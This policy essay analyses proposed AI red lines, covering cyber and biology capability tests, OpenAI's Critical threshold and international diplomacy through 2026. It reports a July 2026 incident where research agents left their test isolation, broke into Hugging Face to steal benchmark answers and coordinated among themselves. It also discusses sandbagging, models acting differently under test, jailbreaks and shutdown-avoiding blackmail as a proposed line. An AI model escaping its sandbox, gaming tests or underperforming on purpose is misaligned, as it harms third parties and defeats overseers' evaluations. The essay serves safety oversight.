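The tests for cyberattacks more closely resemble real attacks. AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. In April 2026, it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* after testing the new model from Anthropic. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

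In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version and 3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos's rise from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. If both versions of Mythos had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of progress came from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

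For a ban on ability, the difference between 3 and 6 doesn't matter, because one full takeover is enough. Whether a real network would have stopped the model matters more. The simulation had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so the result shows only that Mythos could take over a badly guarded company. But many companies are badly guarded, and the IDAIS line applies regardless of how well the victim is defended.

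AISI also concluded from the May result that its estimates can change noticeably without the release of a new model, because developers keep training the old one. A regulator who tested a model only on the day of its release could soon be relying on an outdated certificate.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI has tried to write a cyber threshold that testers can apply. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, with no person involved, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owner has taken special care to protect. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

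This is much more specific than "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and applying it doesn't require estimating damages. But the tester must still decide how many systems count as "many" and which are "critical". When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High threshold as vague and said that Critical sounded "extremely high". It also raised the concern that models might give human attackers enormous help before automating anything, which the High threshold might miss.

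About 16 months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the extremely high level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

Even a detailed threshold requires a lot of judgement to apply. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. But its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a second set of tests from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the protections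 of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A browser and an operating system do not obviously count as "many" systems, and OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing all the results together. The framework explicitly allows this, describing the decision as a "holistic judgment" made by the company's leadership with advice from a group of OpenAI leaders.

The finding went against OpenAI's interests, so there is little reason to suspect that the company exaggerated it. A greater worry is that a developer with similar results could decide its model falls just short of the threshold.

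### Forbidding and triggering

The IDAIS line would have ruled out what happened next, because it forbids systems above a certain level of ability, however good their safeguards. Crossing one of OpenAI's thresholds instead triggers duties. The company may sell a model at High once it has reduced the risk enough, while a model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. The framework's strictest instruction is to "halt further development", but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

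OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes how the company slowed down. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It had also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required stricter isolation for any work on Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in a single announcement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

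OpenAI announced that Astra would become generally available soon, but it planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The finding that the safeguards were sufficient came only 25 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. That may have been long enough, but outsiders had little means of checking. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it was still promising an update, although Astra might already have reached that level. A halt that ends once the company has specified its own standard is a weak constraint if the company is in a hurry.

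One large advantage of a trigger is that the developer has less to lose by telling the truth. OpenAI's admission of 7 August led to weeks of delay, but under a prohibition the company might have lost the whole model. A company facing that loss would have an enormous incentive to find the evidence inconclusive. The words "cannot rule out" also show that OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for precautions, much as the Venice signatories had wanted, although the company judged the case itself rather than a public authority.

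The other argument for triggers is that Astra can find flaws for the people who have to repair them, and an outright ban would remove that benefit along with the danger. But that argument depends on whether the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers that watch for misuse, so the true figure is probably much lower, but a company that sells a model above the line is relying on those layers.

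Developers also tend to loosen their triggers. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had earlier promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 framework dropped that limit, and it allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than nothing, but the least careful developer still has some influence over everyone else's threshold.

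### Did the Hugging Face intrusion cross the line?

In July 2026 a test of cyber ability turned into a real attack. OpenAI was running several of its models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of tasks in attacking software, without the safeguards it applies to models on sale. The test machines were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but the models reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test solutions. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed this on 21 July.

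According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible.

To cross the IDAIS line, a system must be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious loss. The Hugging Face incident was a cyberattack, and it seems to have been autonomous. OpenAI's staff had asked for attacks on a practice target, but nobody had asked for one on Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

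Serious loss is harder to establish. Two companies had to investigate and repair their systems, which must have been expensive, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. If the line requires an attack that did serious damage, the incident may not have crossed it.

But the IDAIS cyber line is about what a system can do. Agents with this much control over a company's servers could presumably have deleted or sold what they found. In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may explain why the damage was limited, but it doesn't make the agent less capable. On the most natural reading of the line, these models had crossed it. The intrusion is stronger evidence of this than any simulation, because Hugging Face had real defences.

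Deciding what counts as the "system" complicates testing. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another, shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI believes this made them far more capable together than any one would have been alone. An inspector who tested a single copy might have correctly found that it could not cross the line, and many copies could still have crossed it once they began to cooperate.

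The case is also awkward for OpenAI's threshold. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, at High. By calling Astra the first model it was placing at Critical, OpenAI implied that it had not given that rating to the research model behind most of the intrusion. Yet that model's agents had found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, or that the agents had relied partly on exposed passwords, and it may be right on both points. Still, the episode suggests that a model can do something most people would consider well over a red line, and a careful reader could still argue that it doesn't meet the definition.

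Good access to the evidence did not produce a quick answer either. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how far it went. The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following days. OpenAI's alarms flagged the activity on 19 July, and the company connected it with the intrusion a day later. A foreign inspector visiting weekly would hardly have done better than OpenAI, which owned the machines and all the logs.

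The incident is also relevant to replication. In 2025, AISI had found that models were weakest at the later stages of replication, where they must get onto new machines and keep their access. In July 2026, agents spent days on machines where they should not have been, and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI describes this as an intrusion and not as a model copying itself, so it shows only part of replication. Still, the reassuring 2025 finding about the later stages now looks out of date.

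Inspectors' tests for dangerous abilities could also cause harm themselves. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it hard tasks and plenty of time. OpenAI did all of this, and it led to a breach of somebody else's network. Any law that requires such thorough tests also has to specify how strictly testers must isolate them.

### Does a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

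A test of weapons assistance has to include people, which makes it slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

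The volunteers worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Their tasks stood in for the steps that turn a known genetic sequence into a virus, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the volunteers the techniques or told them which materials to use. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

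Four of the 77 volunteers with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they observed, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

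Other measures favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% learned to grow cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes everything from a modest handicap to a large advantage. They also did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance.

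A breach of the IDAIS weapons line requires that AI "substantially increase" somebody's ability, but the signatories never specified whether to measure the increase in percentage points or as a ratio. Whether the trial shows that the models of 2025 stayed within the line depends on that choice. On the main measure, the result was 1.4 percentage points worse with AI, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. For this kind of user, the models would therefore pass if a law set the limit at an increase of 10 points. They would not pass if the limit were a doubling of the success rate, because an effect of 2.62 times is still possible.

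The ratio seems the better measure for weapons that could kill thousands. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, the gain would be only 0.2 percentage points, but the danger would triple. Ratios are very hard to measure when almost everybody fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a conventional trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

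The trial had other problems that more volunteers would not have solved. The red line refers to the ability to "design" weapons, but the trial mostly measured whether people could handle cells and liquids. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The volunteers also did the tasks separately and did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. The trial did not include experienced biologists, who might ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

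Evidence from written work, by contrast, suggests that AI helps non-experts. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, using either AI models or only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the result. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate and still a big effect. Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI help.

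These findings don't really contradict the trial, because a good plan is only part of the work. But an inspector who takes "design" literally would give more weight to the written plans and might well find a breach. One who cares whether a weapon would result would rely on the laboratory results and find the evidence inconclusive.

Two newer models appeared before the trial ended, and its results were half a year old when Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. A trial like this could work as a condition of release if the developer had to wait for the results, but it can't keep up with a company that releases a new model every few months.

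### When a failure is not evidence

The figures calculated at the start of this section, 26% for ten failures and 1% for 300, assume that the testers tried as hard as a determined user would and that the model performed as well as it could.

Testers often don't try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. AISI found that in late 2024 better scaffolds, the software built around a model, raised success on a well-known set of programming tasks by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. In the same data, a new model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold months after testing found it below that threshold, because someone built a better scaffold. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".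 Hong and colleagues' volunteers had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for advice, so a practised user might have got more out of the same models.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is a more basic problem. AISI confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automatic detection. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that reasoned openly about underperforming, and found none. By the earlier arithmetic, that puts the rate of such open reasoning below about 0.1%, provided the monitor would have detected it, but the monitor could not detect a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons. AISI also reports that in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently.

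If a model recognises the test, more attempts don't help. Three hundred runs then can't be counted as 300 independent pieces of evidence, because a single cause could explain every failure. The 1% limit would be meaningless, even though it would look the same in the tester's report.

By 2026 models were reasoning closely about how testers scored them. During the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents found the published description of ExploitGym and tried to work out what its scoring program would accept. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they expected the program to check how they had found them as well. OpenAI's version had no such check, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy it.

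A success usually proves an ability, but in that episode a high score on ExploitGym would have shown only that the agents could steal the answers. An inspector therefore needs the full record of the run, not just the score, to see how the model reached its result.

Test design can make this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have no known solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages to one another. Testers need hard tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, but impossible tasks mostly show what the model does when honest work fails.

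OpenAI later used the hardest tasks to build a new test of this behavior, in which the surrounding security systems contained tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. If the test consisted of 50 runs, for example, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Astra's result is also reassuring only if the model could not tell that the targets were bait.

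## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced a petition at a United Nations meeting in New York calling on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) reports that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch. The campaign's website now reports more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

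Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Yao, who had signed the IDAIS red lines, also signed the Global Call. Other signatories include former presidents, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and employees of the Western AI companies that had been absent in Beijing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals and did not commit their companies.

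The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. It says the lines should be "clear and verifiable" and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". But the organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together.

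The Call probably left its red lines unspecified so that many people could sign it. An economist who wants to ban killer robots, for example, may have no view on AI that improves itself. But compliance can be verified only if a line is specific. Until someone writes one down, inspectors won't know what to look for, and a government can welcome the Call without giving anything up.

The deadline is also unclear. The Call demands a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' list of next steps asks for much less by then. States could start work on a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could launch treaty talks. Governments could take either step by the deadline and still be years away from a binding rule.

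### Ten examples

The campaign gives ten examples of possible red lines, six on "uses" and four on "behaviors". It explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a definition of capability. The table regroups the examples by what each would restrict.

| Example | Campaign's heading | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or take critical command decisions | Use | Use |
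| Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | Use | Use |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Use |
| Systems that pass for human without disclosure | Use | Behaviour |
| Sexual images of children, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Use | Behaviour |
| Persuasion above human expert level, used to manipulate large populations | Use | Capability and use together |
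| Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Capability |
| Deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Capability |
| Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Behaviour | Capability |
| Systems that people cannot switch off at once after losing control | Behaviour | Capability |

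As with the IDAIS lines, the labels affect who is in breach, because a model that can copy itself but has never done so violates only a ban on the capability. The persuasion example requires both the ability and the misuse, so a company could lawfully build a superhuman persuader as long as nobody used it on a large population.

The examples also apply at different times. The cyber line forbids only "uncontrolled release", so OpenAI's plan to give a small group of testers early access to Astra's most advanced abilities would probably comply. The replication line covers development as well, so a developer could break it before anyone outside the company had seen the model.

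That line reworks the IDAIS one and improves on it in one respect. The only test is whether a human authorised the copying, which removes the doubt about "assistance" that made the Fudan trials hard to judge. But it still doesn't settle how long a standing permission lasts, and it adds the word "significantly", whose meaning the parties could dispute.

### Checking three of the lines

An inspector could check compliance with the red line on AI impersonation by phone, without access to the model or the company's staff. She would call a company's customer service 300 times, record the calls, and ask each time whether she is talking to a person. If an AI system claims to be human even once, the recording proves a breach. If it never does, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

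One hard case would be a manager whose AI assistant writes her emails while she glances at each one before it goes out. The recipients believe they are corresponding with her, and in a sense they are. The method is also useless against a criminal who clones somebody's voice for a single call, because he has no customer service line that anyone could call to check. It does work on businesses that could lose their reputation or licence, and they are still a large part of the problem.

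Self-replication is harder to check because inspectors need the model, the hardware to run it and an isolated place to do so. Even then, they could disagree about the test setup and what a failure proves, as they could over the AISI and Fudan results.

Nuclear command is the hardest of the three to verify. The inspector would have to examine the systems that a nuclear state guards most closely, and the state would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy who knew how launch orders travel could try to block them. Even full access might not show whether a human really controls the launch decision. A warning system might report incoming missiles, recommend a launch and give an officer four minutes to decide. The officer formally makes the decision, but he may never have rejected a recommendation in his career. A government could test for this by slipping false alarms into exercises and counting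 how many its officers reject, but its rivals would have to take the results on trust.

Yet the United States and China have come closer to accepting this line than any other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding was recorded in a sentence in the accounts of their meeting, and it included no inspections or penalties. It was also narrower than the campaign suggests. The organisers describe their nuclear example as "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China", but the two presidents mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. The example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which could include putting forces on alert or judging whether an attack has begun.

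They could agree on this partly because it required little of them. No president wants to hand that decision to a machine, and neither country had to accept inspections. The Call's requirement that red lines be verifiable may therefore steer governments away from the promises they find easiest to make. That makes a quick agreement less likely, but it is not a reason to drop the requirement.

### Trying to write the lines in London

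On 4 December 2025, ten weeks after the launch, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately to work on specific red lines. They came from governments, AI companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The meeting was part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference series held in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. It notes that the red lines it lists "do not represent full consensus" but had "notable support".

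The participants agreed on seven areas of concern, from biological weapons to the courts. Writing prohibitions was difficult for a familiar reason, which is that clear ones cover the wrong things and broad ones are hard to apply.

On self-improvement, for example, some participants proposed banning systems that update their own weights in real time. An inspector could check this fairly easily by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights taken on different days. But the ban would not cover the main way AI now speeds up AI research, which is by writing code and running experiments for the next model while its own weights stay the same. In Altman's terms, the line is precise but incomplete. Participants pointed out that AI was already contributing to research in this way and that the improvement was continuous, so any limit on it would look arbitrary.

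Another proposal would bar advanced models from using large financial and cloud computing services, to stop them from acquiring resources. Read literally, it would prohibit a coding agent from renting 20 servers to run its tests. The participants also doubted that it would work, since a capable model might persuade a person to open an account for it.

The line on weapons, by contrast, would forbid AI systems to give any information that "can assist malicious actors" in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It drops the word "substantially", which caused so much difficulty in the IDAIS version, but a good answer to a student's question about chlorine could also assist a malicious actor. A developer could comply only by refusing to discuss a good deal of ordinary chemistry, so in practice somebody would have to restore a threshold.

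The sharpest disagreement, in the discussion of manipulation, was over evidence. The participants could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that an AI system had caused a particular person's psychological harm. One suggestion was to use uplift studies, with an extra comparison in which AI does the whole task. Several participants objected that if the industry can insist on "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts, some harms will never be dealt with. They have a point, because a trial can measure how far one conversation shifts an opinion, but it can't easily measure how two years with an AI companion affect a teenager. The alternative is to punish companies for harms that nobody can demonstrate, which a court would be reluctant to do. The Venice signatories would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would decide such cases without improving the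 evidence.

They also disagreed about children's access to AI. Some wanted strict bans, while others warned that bans could violate children's freedom of expression or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI systems. On weapons of mass destruction, several preferred to extend existing treaties through court rulings, because a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker. On autonomous weapons, some trusted the long-running UN talks, while others feared that non-democratic states would stall them or weaken the result.

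The participants agreed much more about who should do the checking. Compulsory tests by independent evaluators before release had strong support, as did tamper-proof records of what developers had claimed about their systems. Under one proposal, governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private certifiers to test models against it. A possible penalty would be the loss of an operating licence, so the proposal at least addresses the question of consequences. But if developers choose and pay their own certifiers, they will tend to choose lenient ones, so the government would need to inspect the certifiers.

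They also broadly agreed not to wait for an ambitious treaty. They thought it most practical to work on one red line at a time through existing coalitions, public procurement and national law. This seems realistic, but it is awkward for the Call. One of its organisers had convened the meeting, and 13 months before the Call's deadline, participants were advising against relying on the kind of agreement it demanded.

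The campaign is more hopeful. After six workshops in five countries, it reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently", and it sees this as a sign of potential convergence. But the organisers invited the participants, and the campaign's website lists all six areas among its examples, so "independently" is an overstatement. People who agree that offensive cyber capabilities are a problem may also still be far from agreeing on which model to ban.

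### Why a known threshold helps

The organisers argue that even rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters" that would cross their borders. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether such a common interest is enough to avoid a disaster. They studied climate change through a laboratory game in which players bought chips with real money.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes a game played by students in groups of ten. Each player had €20 at risk and €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost each player 10 cents apiece, and the next ten cost €1 apiece. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, disaster struck and each member lost €15. Players could propose targets and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

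Suppose each player plans to buy 15 chips, so that the group reaches exactly 150. Each spends €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids the disaster. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1, but the group falls to 149 and she loses €15, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid her. So nobody gains by cheating as long as the others keep their word. The players have a coordination problem, and most groups solved it.

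Cooperation collapsed in another version, where the computer drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 chips after the players had made their choices. At 150 chips, the group now has an even chance of disaster. A player who drops one expensive chip still saves €1 but raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs her an expected 15 cents, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid, so she gains 80 cents overall. For the whole group, the chip is worth ten times 20 cents, or €2, which is twice its price. All ten players therefore want the chip to be bought, but each would rather someone else bought it.

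In another version, the threshold was fixed at 150 and the loss was uncertain, somewhere between €10 and €20. Players could largely cope with this uncertainty, but not with uncertainty about the threshold.

The 2014 experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, narrowed the range of possible thresholds to see how much certainty groups needed to avoid disaster. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, contributing one fewer chip adds 1/w to the risk. Going by the payoffs, an expensive chip is roughly worth buying when 15/w + 0.05 is more than 1, which is when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg did find such a divide. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow but almost inevitably failed when it was wide. A modest improvement in the science would therefore not help if it left the range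 too wide.

### Does this apply to AI?

Nobody can even state the range for AI. Researchers don't know how capable a system would have to be to escape human control, or even which scale to measure capability on, and some well-informed people doubt that the danger is real. By the experiments' logic, these are about the worst conditions for cooperation. A company that cancels a training run bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit of a slightly lower risk.

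It is more encouraging that two countries dominate AI, whereas the experiment had ten equal players. If only two players shared the same €2 benefit from an expensive chip, each would get €1 back for the €1 she spent and would have little or no temptation to withhold it. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that an American-Chinese bargain needs less altruism than an agreement among 193 states.

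The students also had no warning before the disaster. Governments may get one, and the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 was arguably an example. Warnings could make cooperation easier by narrowing the range of plausible danger points. But they show only that the danger is nearer than people had thought, without showing how far away it still is.

A treaty could set a clear threshold at some agreed level of ability or compute, but it would also have to punish whoever crosses it. The group that bought 149 chips lost everything at stake, whereas a developer who goes slightly over an agreed line does not set off a disaster, so the treaty has to impose a loss itself. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the campaign cites as a precedent, did something like this by restricting trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed outside it.

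If that is right, exactly where a line is drawn matters less than whether crossing it is certain to have painful consequences. The Call asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms" but doesn't name one. In a fuller answer, the organisers say that a treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license systems and impose "severe penalties", and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would verify compliance. That would deal with a company that disobeys its government, but not with the harder case of a government that protects its company.

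### The United Nations in 2026

The Call's organisers had hoped that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states, would define a set of red lines when it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The opening produced broader appeals. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls under which "machines can inform, but humans must decide, and answer". The most specific proposal was a child safety pledge that no company should allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. This matches one of the campaign's ten examples of red lines, but a pledge binds only those who make it. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, after the Call's deadline.

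On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on international red lines. He also suggested a possible red line, saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

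Türk's test is useful because investigators can establish from the logs whether an escape happened. By that test, OpenAI's agents had already crossed the line in July. But whether a model escapes depends on the test environment as well as the model's capability. A fairly weak model can get out of a badly configured environment, and a much stronger one may stay inside a good one, so a ban based on escapes would partly punish poor engineering. Inspectors would also learn of a violation only after it had happened.

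Later that month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). This was probably the closest governments came to the willing coalition the organisers had in mind, but the leaders had not opened negotiations on a list of prohibitions. On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris whose promises included ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions.

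Autonomous weapons, another of the Call's ten examples, were the clearest test of its approach. Governments had been discussing them for well over a decade, and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. At a conference in Geneva in November, nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) explains that the forum requires every member to agree. On 21 November the delegates agreed to work for two more years towards a possible accord but did not commit to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

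The organisers think red lines are feasible because they represent the "lowest common denominator" among states. But when states decide by consensus, the lowest common denominator is whatever the most reluctant military power will accept. Autonomous weapons are in some ways an easier subject than self-replication, since people broadly understand what it means for a machine to choose and kill a target. If 14 years of talks had not produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons, 15 months was very little time to agree on the rest of the list.

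### The United States and China

The US and China agreed in May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, to hold an official dialogue on AI, and they settled its form at their September summit. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name did not mean that the two countries planned to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense.

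Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims is a prohibition, but they are useful, and a shared method of testing would be a step towards verifiable lines.

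The main result Bessent announced afterwards was that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but it may also require less. An officer who presses a button when the software prompts him could count as "involved", whereas human control implies that he could sensibly decide otherwise. Somebody would also have to decide which operations are "major", which would presumably include a strike by 500 drones but not a strike by one.

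VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement also appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

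A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) had warned that strategic competition might overshadow the dialogue unless both governments brought their policies into line with their stated aims. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened China's access to advanced chips. Each government still has reasons to avoid an accidental war, so the military understanding may hold without a written agreement. But if a rule exists only in one minister's television interview, the other side has nothing to cite if somebody breaks it.

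### The deadline

In late November 2026 there was no international agreement on AI red lines, and nothing suggested that governments would reach one in the five weeks left before the Call's deadline. Even the organisers' smaller goal of launching negotiations looked out of reach. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres was asking countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year. That moves the target to late 2027, and the request is no longer specifically for red lines.

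Some critics, including Anthony Aguirre, think appeals of this kind are too general to achieve much. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI and whose founder, Max Tegmark, signed the Call. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomes the September speeches at the General Assembly but asks each country to act at once. He wants licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities and the exclusion of non-compliant companies from national markets. These measures don't need a treaty, and market exclusion could provide the certain penalty that the Call lacks. But a country without a large market would have little leverage on its own, and President Trump rejected any international scheme in the week of the speeches.

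Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic, and argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, drafting red lines still has some value, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever text is ready. But the crisis might have to be much worse than the Hugging Face intrusion, which alarmed many leaders but led to declarations rather than negotiations.

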